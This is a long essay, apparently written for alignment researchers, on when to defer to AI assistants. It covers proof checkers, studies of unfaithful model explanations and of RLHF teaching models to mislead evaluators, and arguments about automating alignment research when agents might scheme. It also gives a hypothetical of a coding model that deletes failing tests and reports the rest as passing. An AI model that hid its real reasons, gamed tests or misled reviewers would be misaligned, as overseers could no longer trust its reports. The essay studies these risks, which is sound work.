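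His two reasons work well together because they tend to fail in different ways. Lean checks the last step of a long proof as reliably as the first, but it will accept a proof of a theorem that isn't the conjecture. Experts may overlook a gap in a long argument, but people who have worked on a conjecture and can write their own account of the proof would probably notice if it proved something else. Suppose a certificate for a false result gets through one time in 50 and expert readers miss the problem one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both happen only one time in 500.

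Aaronson could also judge, without following the proof, whether the formalised conjecture matched the one he had posed. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, says that the researchers formalised both their main theorem and their formulation of the original conjecture. Someone still had to compare that formulation with the original, and few people are better placed to do so than Aaronson. Swayne also notes that the theorem bounds how often a computer must read its input but sets no general limit on total computing time. A reader who took the certificate as evidence that quantum computers are useless would have no judgment to defer to, because Lean has not checked that claim.

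### Knowledge from an opaque source

Philosophers have discussed computer proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle is that people are entitled by default to believe what they are told. In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), he argued that a person can know a theorem a priori through a computer, meaning that her justification doesn't rest on observation even though she needed a machine to get it.

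Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with Burge about Appel and Haken, whose program automated steps that a mathematician would have taken. They deny that the same holds for a language model, because nobody can say what kind of reasoning produced its answer. But they argue that adding a proof checker solves this problem if the checker automates the way people check proofs, even if the model stays opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to read.

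This answers Duede's earlier worry about neural networks, but only for output that Lean can check. The argument matters in practice even if the researcher doesn't care whether her knowledge is a priori. When Lean checks the proof of her bound, she no longer needs the assistant's track record on proofs. She relies instead on a checker with public rules, much as she relies on her own script to measure the probe's accuracy. She also relies on whoever compared the formal statement with the intended one.

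### When explanations persuade without helping

Most of an assistant's reasons are in ordinary prose, which no proof checker can verify. Experiments suggest that such explanations don't help people catch mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law school admission test questions with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right.

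Fok and Weld (2023) reviewed studies of this kind in *In Search of Verifiability* and argued that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person verify the answer. For example, if someone has to decide which exit of a maze is reachable and the system draws the route, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. If the system instead shows her which parts of the maze most influenced its answer, she learns more about the system but can't check the answer any more easily.

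Later experiments used language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions and a model's answers. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

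The participants were mostly answering questions outside their own work, so a specialist might do better. Still, the results fit Fok and Weld's argument. A reader can open a source or see a contradiction on the page, but a fluent paragraph with neither gives her nothing to test. The researcher can ask for reasons she can check, such as a line number in her code, a page in a paper, or a small dataset on which her method gives the wrong result. For example, Buzzard had read through an AI-written exposition himself before a company's formalisation tool returned an explicit counterexample to one of the exposition's claims. When he looked again, he found that the text was wrong.

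### Reasons that the assistant leaves out

An explanation may also omit what produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models then chose A more often on new questions and gave plausible arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern. In another version, the user's message suggested an answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

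Models that reason at length before answering have a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are now old, and the figures may not hold for their successors.

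If every step of a complete proof is valid, the theorem holds even if the model found the proof by guessing what its user wanted. Omissions matter when the reasons support a conclusion without proving it, as they do for experimental design. Suppose the assistant approves a researcher's experiment because she sounds attached to it, and then lists four true points in its favour. She could verify all four and never learn of a fifth that counts against it. She should therefore also open a new conversation, describe the design as somebody else's, and ask for the best case against it.

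### Errors that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that human checking could fail on a much larger scale. They consider plans to have AI agents do most alignment research, including the research used to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe, and they assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. Their argument has five steps.

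1. Judging whether a new system is safe requires some tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an honesty test shows about a model's behaviour in use.
2. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the agents will make mistakes, and the ones that remain will resemble the mistakes human reviewers don't catch.
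3. Some mistakes will be unlike human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.
4. Some arguments may rest on concepts or patterns that people can't follow at all.
5. In most fields, later work exposes errors that reviewers missed. In alignment, the first sign of a mistaken safety assessment could be the deployment of a dangerous system.

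They conclude that research could pass extensive human checks and still be catastrophically wrong. Shared assumptions among many papers would add to the danger.

The second step needs care, because errors that are harder to catch aren't necessarily more numerous. Suppose an agent makes eight obvious errors in every 100 pieces of work, of which reviewers catch 90 percent, and two hidden ones, of which they catch 10 percent. On average, 2.6 errors get through. If training reduces the obvious errors to one and doesn't change the number of hidden ones, only 1.9 get through, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the total.

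If training also teaches the agent to produce work that merely looks right, and hidden errors rise to five, the reviewers miss 4.6 errors. They would have trouble telling this case from the good one, because the number of errors they catch falls from 7.4 to 1.1 in the good case and to 1.4 in the bad one.

There is some experimental evidence that training a model on human approval can make it more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) report that after such training, evaluators approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming problems. But the evaluators had only three to ten minutes per answer, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many errors in current models' research are still fairly easy to catch.

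One of three natural replies is to spot-check a random sample of the work. This helps only if the check can find errors that ordinary review misses, for example by rerunning an experiment from scratch or formalising a proof. A second look by the same reviewers would find almost none of these errors. More thorough checks on 300 pieces of work would find about six in the good case above and 15 in the bad one, which is enough to suggest which case applies.

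Another reply is to break a hard judgment into easier ones. This works very well for a proof, since each lemma is easier to check than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts of a safety assessment will still require judgment, for example about how relevant one experiment is to whether an agent has hidden goals. They accept that decomposition is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment.

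Adversarial review, in which a second agent looks for flaws, seems the most promising of the three against the second and third steps. The human judge then has to assess only the flaws the critic points out. A judge might not think to check a file's name, but anyone can see the problem once a critic mentions "scheming_test.py". Critics help less if they share the first agent's blind spots, and they can't help a judge who is unable to follow the argument even with the flaw marked. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviews that rely on better human judgment to be insufficient for this reason.

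So the replies can restore a useful check on much of the work an individual researcher sees, if someone has measured what the checks catch. They don't answer the fourth step, except where a proof checker can be used, and they don't provide the safe feedback that alignment lacks according to the fifth step.

### An hour on the third question

The researcher's third question was whether her experiment tests her hypothesis that the probe detects lying. Suppose the assistant says yes and gives four reasons, and she has an hour to check them.

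| The assistant's reason | Her check | Minutes | What she still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels are accurate | Read 50 random conversations | 25 | That mistakes are also rare in the rest |
| The probe isn't responding to the instruction to lie | Run it on 100 honest answers to prompts that tell the model to lie and then withdraw the instruction | 15 | That nothing else in the prompts gives the lies away |
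| The result isn't a fluke of training | Retrain the probe with five random seeds | 10 | That it would hold on new data |
| An earlier study used the same design | Read that study's methods section | 10 | That the earlier design was sound |

If she finds no wrong labels among the 50, she can conclude only that fewer than about 6 percent are wrong, by the rule of three. The second check is the most valuable because it could settle the matter. If the probe flags 80 of the 100 honest answers as lies, she knows, whatever the assistant thinks, that the experiment as it stands doesn't show that the probe detects lying. If it flags three, she has ruled out the simplest form of the rival explanation.

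She will not have ruled out explanations that neither she nor the assistant has thought of. For instance, a model told to lie might give shorter answers than an honest one, and the probe might be measuring length. She could spend a second hour asking a fresh assistant for such explanations and testing the best of them, but testing cannot show that the list is complete. She also will not have checked whether lies told on instruction resemble those a model tells unprompted, and she would need new data to do so.

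After the first hour, she can say on her own authority that the probe rarely responds to the instruction alone. If she also says that it detects lying, she is still taking the assistant's word that nothing else explains the result.

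## Accepting a conclusion and adopting a framing

Throughout the hour of checks, the researcher assumed that lying is something a probe could find inside a model. If that is a poor way to think about lying, the project could answer the wrong question even with the labels, the random seeds and the earlier study all in order.

A researcher may adopt a way of thinking about lying without ever deciding to. Suppose that in her first week she asked the assistant how to detect lies, and it correctly told her which layer of the model would give the best probe. By acting on the answer, she also adopted a framing. A framing consists of the concepts, question, options and measure of success that someone uses to reach a conclusion, along with a view of which evidence is relevant.

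### Two framings of lying

In its answer, the assistant treats a lie as a gap between what a model internally represents as true and what it says. Another researcher might treat lying as a strategy, in which a model misleads people more often when it benefits from doing so.

| Part of the framing | Lying as a gap | Lying as a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | What the model represents as true, and what it says | What the user comes to believe, and what training rewards |
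| Question | Can a probe detect when the two differ? | When does the model mislead people, and what makes it do so more? |
| Options | Other probes, layers and training sets | Other rewards, instructions and kinds of supervision |
| Relevant evidence | Activations | Users' beliefs before and after a conversation |
| Measure of success | The probe's accuracy on new conversations | A fall in the number of users with false beliefs |

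The framings lead to different judgments in some cases. If a coding model deletes three failing tests and reports that all the remaining tests pass, the report is true, so there is no gap, but the user now thinks the code works. If a model playing a murderer in a story denies the crime, there is a gap, but nobody is fooled.

Suppose that in 1,000 conversations the model knowingly says something false 100 times, and that 60 of these are fiction or jokes and 40 mislead the user. In another 50 conversations it misleads the user with a true statement. In all 90 misleading cases, it does so because training rewarded it. A perfect gap detector would flag all 100 false statements and score 100 percent at detecting knowing falsehoods. If judged on detecting cases where the model misleads users because training rewarded it, the same detector would catch 40 of 90, or 44 percent, and 60 of its 100 flags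 would be false alarms.

Both researchers could accept all these numbers and still run different experiments. One would collect more varied lies to train the probe on, while the other would change the reward and then ask users what they now believe. The assistant could answer all their technical questions correctly without either researcher learning of the other framing.

### Why a good record doesn't carry over

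Most reasons for deferring to a good judge are reasons to think its verdict is true, but a framing is useful or misleading more than it is true or false. *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding* (Camp, 2019) describes frames as devices that express a perspective, a standing tendency to notice certain things and explain them in certain ways. For example, calling a new colleague a bulldozer gives listeners a way to interpret whatever he does next. On Camp's account, a perspective has no content of its own to be true or false, but it is apt if its categories serve people's purposes and match real differences in the world.

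The researcher can't score the assistant's framings the way she scored its verdicts on proofs. She could turn a framing into a testable claim, such as "in the next five years, treating lying as a gap will prevent more deception than treating it as a strategy". But that claim would take five years to settle, and she would need dozens like it to estimate how often the assistant is right.

The researcher may also adopt a framing without noticing. Philosophers of testimony have mostly studied single sentences, which a hearer can understand without believing. But Rachel Fraser, a philosopher at MIT, argues that a hearer can't follow a story without arranging the facts as the storyteller does. Fraser compares two descriptions of a small town. One takes the listener along the highway and tells her where to turn, and the other gives compass directions. The facts are roughly the same, but the first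 description makes it easier to say which way to turn for the church, while the second makes it easier to say whether the church is north of the station.

Fraser concludes that a story can change how people see a subject even if they don't trust the person telling it. She also argues that Burge's Acceptance Principle, which entitles people by default to believe what they are told, doesn't extend to stories. A speaker's apparent rationality may be a reason to think that what she says is true, but it isn't a comparable reason to think that her perspective is good.

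Much research advice isn't a story, though an answer that describes a problem, an obstacle and a way around it is close to one. Columbia University's *Colloquium* (2026) lists a talk in which Fraser asked whether speakers are responsible for the narrative frames they use. This question is even harder to settle for an AI assistant, because probably nobody chose the framing of any particular answer.

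The framing a researcher adopts affects which evidence she then collects. Camp points out that a perspective supplies the categories people use to record their observations and suggests which hypotheses to test. A researcher looking for gaps will save the model's activations and may throw away the users' later messages, which she would need to discover that true statements had misled people.

A framing can also outlast the claim that introduced it. Suppose the assistant says that the model keeps its honest answer in layer 20, and later corrects itself. The researcher may drop that claim but go on looking for the layer that does hold the honest answer. Camp observes that a way of seeing something can remain compelling to people who have rejected it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found something similar with simpler judgments. People who classified simulated medical images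 with help from a biased system made the same kind of error when they later worked without it.

Thinking longer may not reveal the problem to the researcher. People need some signal that they have thought enough, and Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, suggests that they commonly use the feeling of clarity. Real understanding makes it easier to sort cases, explain them and talk about them, so a system of ideas that gives people the same ease without the understanding can lead them to stop too early. Such a system needn't come from anyone who means harm. Nguyen compares it to an excellent pastry shop, which is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat well.

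Numbers are one of his main examples, because a single score is easy to grasp and compare even when it leaves out most of what matters. A score like "the probe is 96 percent accurate" also gives the researcher something to improve every week, and she may feel that she understands lying better each time the number goes up.

Nguyen offers this as a plausible hypothesis that would explain many observations. He also discusses an objection by the philosopher J. D. Trout, who says scientists should ignore the feeling of understanding and ask whether their models make good predictions. Nguyen allows that this may be right for a scientific community working over generations, but a person who must decide something this afternoon can't test everything. The alignment researcher is in both positions. She can reasonably use the feeling to choose a plotting library, but she has time to test predictions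 before she commits three months to a definition of lying.

### Why adopting a framing can be reasonable

Everyone gets framings from other people. Students learn that an enzyme fits its target like a key in a lock long before they can assess the comparison, and they would learn more slowly without it. Camp thinks frames are tools that people can use well or badly, and she rejects the view that they fall outside rational thought. She cites the historian Evelyn Fox Keller, who argued that the idea of genes as a code was productive in the early twentieth century partly because it was vague. It guided where biologists looked without determining what they would find. *Reasoning through narrative* defends stories similarly, arguing that they guide reasoning by shaping people's sense of what is possible, probable or relevant.

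Good results can also justify accepting a framing. Epoché Magazine (2025) presents results as the right test for frameworks in general, and uses Thomas Kuhn's history of science to argue that the test applies to science too. One difficulty is that the measure of success is part of the framing. Under the gap framing, any gain in a probe's accuracy is a success. A fair comparison needs a result that supporters of both framings care about, such as whether an overseer with the probe catches more of the cases in which a model has misled someone.

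The other difficulty is that a mistaken framing can take a long time to correct. As Bowkis and colleagues recall, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Being wrong about the aether caused no disaster, but an alignment researcher can't count on a mistaken account of deception being as harmless.

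These points support relying on an assistant's framing, in Machery's sense, without believing that it is the right one. The researcher can work within the gap framing for a month and decide now what result would make her drop it. An assistant also has an advantage over most teachers because it will supply five framings as readily as one. But the researcher has to ask for them, and a question about layers already presupposes the gap framing.

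### What experiments show about AI suggestions

No experiment has tested whether researchers adopt an assistant's framing of their field. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people writing short essays or discussing policy.

In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and four co-authors had people write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. The suggestions changed both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards (AIhub, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023).

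To investigate how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions on the same topic. The assistant offered a suggestion whenever a writer paused, typically after about two seconds, so many writers were judging its ideas before they had finished thinking of their own. Topics the assistant raised were much more likely to appear in the final essay, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Some of this may be because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already written. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

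Those suggestions came from an old model, based on GPT-3, that the experimenters had deliberately made one-sided. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary assistant built on a recent Gemini model. Its 398 participants wrote about the four-day working week, all with the same four source summaries. The study represented each essay's content as a list of numbers and measured how far the essays in each group spread around their average. The spread was 0.179 for people working alone, 0.187 or 0.188 for the three groups with AI help, and only 0.065 for the model's own essays. So there was no sign that the assistant narrowed the range of what people wrote, though the shared sources may have limited how much any of the essays could vary.

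The average essay did shift, however, which can happen even when a group stays as varied as before. On the main dimension along which the essays differed, those written with an ordinary chatbot were on average about a quarter of the way from the unaided essays to the model's own. This dimension may partly reflect style, and AI text made up an average of 47 percent of these essays, so the shift isn't clear evidence that people's ideas changed as much as their wording.

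Su and colleagues summarise earlier studies of variety, whose results conflict. In two studies from 2024, AI help made different people's essays or ideas more alike, but in one from 2025, seeing many AI-generated examples made a group's ideas more diverse.

The task in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) is closer to research work, because participants listed the possible effects of AI systems. For a companion chatbot, teams with AI help listed 48 percent more effects than teams without it. But the AI's suggestions were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do, while people more often suggested risks that develop over time or across a whole system. A researcher who asks for ten ways her project could fail may therefore get a list that looks complete but leaves out slow or social failures.

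Warnings have had mixed results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds on a policy and hide that it was trying to. Without a warning, their views moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying the chatbot was AI made no real difference (13.1 points), probably because almost everyone already knew. Showing people the chatbot's instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. The shifts would probably be smaller on other topics, because the study used issues on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive.

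*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a sycophantic AI, with 2,610 participants. The two labels that mentioned sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in the AI and their view of its objectivity, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

One explanation for the difference is that people learned from the instructions which way the chatbot was biased, so they knew what to correct for, whereas a general warning leaves that out. If so, telling the alignment researcher that assistants can bias their users would help her less than telling her that this assistant tends to describe deception as something inside the model. But usually nobody has documented such a tendency, because training produced it without anyone choosing it.

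### Ten sound papers and one assumption

A shared framing can do more damage across a body of research than in any single paper. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Unknown to the readers, all ten assume that the right framework for understanding agents is the persona selection model, which explains an AI's behaviour by the character, or persona, it has come to have.

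Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but a hypothetical example illustrates how large the effect can be. Suppose a reader initially thinks the next agent is equally likely to be scheming or not, and that, if the framework is right, each paper's result is twice as likely for an agent that isn't scheming as for one that is. One paper lowers the chance of scheming from 50 percent to 33 percent. Ten independent papers multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and lower the chance to about 0.1 percent.

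Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the framework is wrong, in which case all ten experiments would give the same reassuring results whether or not the agent was scheming. A single paper then lowers the chance of scheming to 35 percent, only two points above the paper's estimate. But the ten papers together lower it only to 9 percent, about ninety times the risk the reader calculated.

Each paper reports its data correctly and draws a conclusion that is very nearly right, and a reviewer could not find a mistake in any of them. The error comes from multiplying the results as though the papers' errors were independent. More research within the framework wouldn't help much. An eleventh such paper would leave the risk at about 9 percent, while an equally strong paper that didn't depend on the framework would cut it to 5 percent.

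People also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI agents, because copies of one model have the same training and can produce far more papers. Reading only the few most important papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but if an agent selects them, the reader has to trust its view of what is important. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from engineers who map how the parts of a safety argument depend on one another, though such a map can include only assumptions that somebody has noticed.

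The alignment researcher faces a small version of this problem when the assistant tells her that ten studies support probes as lie detectors. The summary may be accurate, but if all ten define a lie as a gap between what a model believes and what it says, they offer no evidence about a model that misleads people with true statements. Before counting the studies, she should ask what shared assumption, if false, would make them all wrong.

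### Noticing a framing before adopting it

The researcher would have something to compare the assistant's answer with if she wrote down her own formulation first. If she has written "lying means getting someone to believe something false", she will probably notice when the assistant starts talking about layers. Several of the brainstorming participants also said they preferred to come up with their own ideas first.

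The evidence suggests that writing first reduces copying, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Su and colleagues gave one group an assistant that only coached them until they had written a position and a supporting argument. AI text made up 27 percent of their essays, compared with 47 percent for people with an ordinary chatbot, and their sessions took no longer. But another group, whose assistant became available on a timer whether or not they had written anything, copied just as little (25 percent). So the coaching or the delay may have mattered more than stating a position. More than a third of the timer group finished before the assistant would write for them, which would have reduced copying by itself.

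Su and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which writers had more original ideas if they thought alone before getting AI help. In a 2026 study they describe, early help improved critical thinking when people were short of time, but could make it worse when they had enough. A researcher choosing a definition for a three-month project has enough time. But her first formulation may not be her own if she learned it from papers that share the assistant's framing.

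Asking for rival framings works differently, by showing her options she hadn't thought of. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared two ways of making people examine an AI's plan for a writing task. One listed the plan's assumptions, and the other asked what-if questions. In interviews, seven participants said the list helped them more in evaluating the plan critically, because it brought out hidden premises, and five said the what-if questions helped more. These impressions don't show that participants caught more mistakes.

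The rival framings may also be more alike than they appear. If an assistant treats risks mainly as properties of a model, its five framings of lying could all describe the model and leave out the user. The researcher could ask it to describe lying as a fraud investigator or a child psychologist would, or consult a real one. She should also say what she wants the definition for, since Camp's test of aptness depends on the purpose.

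She can also restate a result without the framing's vocabulary. "The probe detects lies with 96 percent accuracy" becomes "the classifier distinguishes false answers the model was instructed to give from honest ones 96 percent of the time". Anyone reading the second version can see that the result covers neither unprompted lies nor true statements that mislead. None of these experiments tested restatement, so the case for it rests on reasoning about how it works. A result about the world should still hold when stated in other terms, but one that depends on the framing will become narrower or hard to state at all.

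It would also help to restate the ten papers' results without mentioning personas. Some might then show only that an agent behaved well in a conversation where it had no reason to behave badly.

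## Which research judgments to hand over and which to keep

A researcher who tested the assistant, checked its reasons and asked for rival framings on every question would have little time left for research, so she has to choose which questions to check this carefully. AI companies face the same choice on a larger scale, since many plan to have AI systems do most alignment research. People who have written about those plans largely agree that AI can take over work whose results others can test, but they disagree about whether success at that work is a reason to trust AI with the rest.

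### Starting with the work that people can check

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" work by a measurement, such as how often a model flatters its users. In normal science they ask looser questions, such as whether a result supports a hypothesis, but they can use further experiments or mathematics to answer them. In conceptual research they can only think and argue. His examples include philosophy and some parts of alignment research, such as working out how future systems might become dangerous.

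Whether research counts as conceptual depends on what evidence is available when someone has to judge it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions. By this standard, the alignment researcher's questions about her proof, her code and her experiment are mostly normal science, while the question of how to conceive of lying is conceptual. Whether the project deserves three months is also closer to conceptual, because she has to decide before the results arrive.

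Carlsmith would automate the testable part of alignment research first, then use that automated research to study how to judge the conceptual part. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who overlook them, and measure whether hearing two AI systems debate the arguments helps those people spot the mistakes. They could also train a system on easy problems, test it on harder ones that they can still check, and use the result to predict how well it will do on problems they can't check.

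There is good evidence for the first half of this plan. In the tests of research judgment, AI agents outperformed experienced researchers' ideas at reducing ten measurable failures. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that this success may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. There is less evidence for the second half. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that his team worked on hard tasks without clear answers for much of 2025 and made little progress. He adds that automating alignment research may not require solving that problem first.

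The testable part is also hard to separate from the rest. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent searching for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret what the model does. A researcher who hands over the search also hands over those decisions, unless she makes them first.

### Whether graders need to know the answers

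Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objects that people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones can't certify that a machine judges them well. He imagines a foundation that runs an essay contest about what it is getting wrong, where the judges always choose a reassuring entry. An AI system trained on those judges' verdicts would learn to reassure them too.

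Joshua Clymer (2025) argues in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* that graders don't need to know the right conclusions if they can recognise good ways of reaching them. They would score a system on how it responds to new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. To keep their own opinions from affecting the scores, they would use questions on which they have no strong views, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment.

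Developers would then test the method on answers that the system hasn't seen. They might leave everything after 2020 out of its training data and check whether it forecasts later events better than people do and rediscovers the main results in major research fields. For an important decision, several systems with slightly different training would research and debate the question. Clymer thinks developers should defer if this produces better conclusions than people would otherwise reach, even if the systems keep some human biases.

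The held-out tests answer part of Yudkowsky's objection, because they are scored against later events rather than graders' opinions. But they cover only questions that events have settled. A system could forecast elections very well and still judge poorly which definition of lying will matter in ten years. One commenter on Clymer's post says that critics worry less about obviously bad research than about subtly bad research that looks good. Clymer replies that systems trained to improve their own work would look for subtle mistakes too, to the extent that people do. He accepts that the proposal fails if a system only pretends to share its developers' aims.

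### Handing over one task at a time

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), uses "deferring" more broadly than philosophers do. He means having AI systems do nearly all the work of aligning their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. He also describes partial deference, in which people hand over some tasks and keep others. For instance, if AI systems were good at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later systems could take over.

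Greenblatt says a system needs to be wise to handle tasks that nobody can check, meaning it reasons well even with little or no feedback. It should be calibrated across many subjects, open to changing its mind and free of motivated reasoning, and it should anticipate safety problems. It must also apply those abilities even when nobody can tell whether it does.

He suggests several ways to test for this. Developers could check whether a system reproduces or improves on unpublished conceptual research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations that study risks from AI. They could also deliberately train some systems with worse supervision. If those systems did much worse on hard tasks, the best supervision people can provide might not be good enough for even harder tasks.

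Greenblatt doesn't expect such tests to give high assurance. People might need many months or years to check a conceptual project that would take them several years to do, so they couldn't test many systems this way. He is less worried about how much alignment researchers disagree over what good judgment looks like. He thinks a system that reasoned as well as the more thoughtful of them would probably be good enough, and that a plan that relied on the researchers themselves would have the same problem.

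### Where they disagree

None of these writers disputes that AI systems can be good at mathematics or at running experiments, but they differ on whether reliability in those areas predicts reliability on conceptual questions. Carlsmith, Clymer and Greenblatt think it can, if researchers measure how performance changes as tasks get harder to check and can rule out deception. Yudkowsky doubts that people could recognise success, and Bowkis and colleagues consider the prediction an unsolved problem.

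Experiments can narrow this disagreement but can't settle it, because even a steady trend in accuracy wouldn't prove anything about questions with no answer key. At present, models' skill at technical questions is a poor predictor of their skill at choosing projects, so a researcher needs separate evidence before she defers to them on which projects to choose.

They also differ on what to do when time is short. With plenty of time, people could keep making a judgment themselves until the evidence improved. Carlsmith lists other ways to avoid depending on AI for alignment research: the problem might prove easy, advanced AI might arrive slowly, governments might agree to a long pause, or scientists might learn to emulate human brains on computers. He thinks counting on any of them would be unwise. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike argues that developers can gradually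 improve their safeguards with each model, while Yudkowsky fears that there isn't enough time.

Greenblatt would compare deference with whatever people could achieve in the time left. He thinks deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and would much prefer to buy more time. But he says it could make sense as a "hail mary" if there were little enough time, even with systems that were probably scheming. In Machery's terms, the developers would then be relying on the systems without believing them, since a deadline can make deference the best option available but isn't evidence that the systems are right.

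An alignment researcher rarely has to decide immediately whether to believe the assistant about her project, because she can usually take another week to check.

### Six questions to ask before deferring

She can decide how much weight to give an answer by asking these questions in order.

1. *Is there a record on this kind of question?* She needs to know how often the assistant is right and how often she is. Without such a record she has little reason to defer, but she may still be able to use the assistant's reasons.
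2. *Does the record hold under these conditions?* It may not if the release, the settings or the wording has changed, or if one of Lange's grounds for withholding deference applies, such as evidence the assistant hasn't seen.
3. *Are the assistant's aims in doubt?* If the pleasing answer might differ from the right one, she should count only the part of the record where that was also true.
4. *Can she check the reasons?* If she can do so cheaply, she should, and then she needs the record only for whatever she hasn't checked.
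5. *Is she adopting a framing?* A record of correct conclusions doesn't show that the question was a good one, so she should write down her own version before she reads the assistant's.
6. *What would an undetected error cost?* The answer determines how strong the rest of her evidence has to be.

She can skip most of this when very little is at stake. If the assistant recommends a plotting library and she doesn't like it, she can switch to another the same afternoon.

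The assistant's aims also affect how much weight its reasons deserve when the researcher can't check them. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. That is good evidence if Bob couldn't have invented such a story, but poor evidence if he is brilliant at inventing them. Similarly, a detailed and consistent case for the researcher's project is weak evidence if the assistant could write an equally good case for a bad project.

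### Stakes and second chances

High stakes lower the error rate that a researcher can accept without checking, though they don't make the assistant any less likely to be right. Suppose a check takes three hours and would catch any mistake. If she would lose 30 hours to an undetected mistake, the check is worth doing only when the chance of a mistake is above 10 percent. If she would lose 3,000 hours, that threshold falls to 0.1 percent.

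The two cases require very different records. By the rule of three, 30 correct answers in a row let her be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 10 percent. For the same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent, she would need 3,000, and she is unlikely ever to have that many proofs like hers with known answers. So when an error would do serious damage, even a perfect record is rarely enough, and she also needs a check that fails in different ways from the assistant, such as Lean or an independent experiment.

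A researcher can often limit the damage an assistant's mistake would do. A script that might overwrite her raw data is dangerous to run on the assistant's word, but if she copies the data first, a mistake would lose her only the time it takes to restore the copy.

The same approach works for the project. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that it isn't worth doing. If she commits to all twelve weeks, she will waste 4.8 of them on average. Now suppose that half of all bad projects, and no good ones, show a clear warning sign in the first week. If she stops when she sees one, her expected waste falls to 2.6 weeks, even though the assistant's advice is no better.

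Being able to undo a mistake helps only if the researcher can discover it. If the loader attaches the wrong labels without raising an error, she could easily undo the mistake, but she may publish before she learns of it.

Some errors in alignment research become apparent only when they cause harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, calls the tasks where this can happen "unsafe to verify". Carlsmith contrasts them with research on making AI more capable, where a mistake may ruin a training run but the developers can try again.

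How much evidence the researcher needs about her probe depends on how people will use it. If she is writing a workshop paper, other researchers can easily correct her mistakes. But if a company plans to cite the probe as a reason to release a model, she needs far more evidence for the same verdict on the same experiment.

### Verdicts on the five questions

The verdicts below apply to a researcher who uses one of the best current assistants and has tested it on proofs and code like hers, but not on experimental design.

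| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the proof of the bound hold? | Defer | The assistant makes fewer mistakes than she does on such proofs, and Lean can check the steps before she publishes. |
| Does the code compute what it should? | Defer with checks | The assistant's record is good, but a wrong label raises no error message, and a test on data with known labels takes minutes. |
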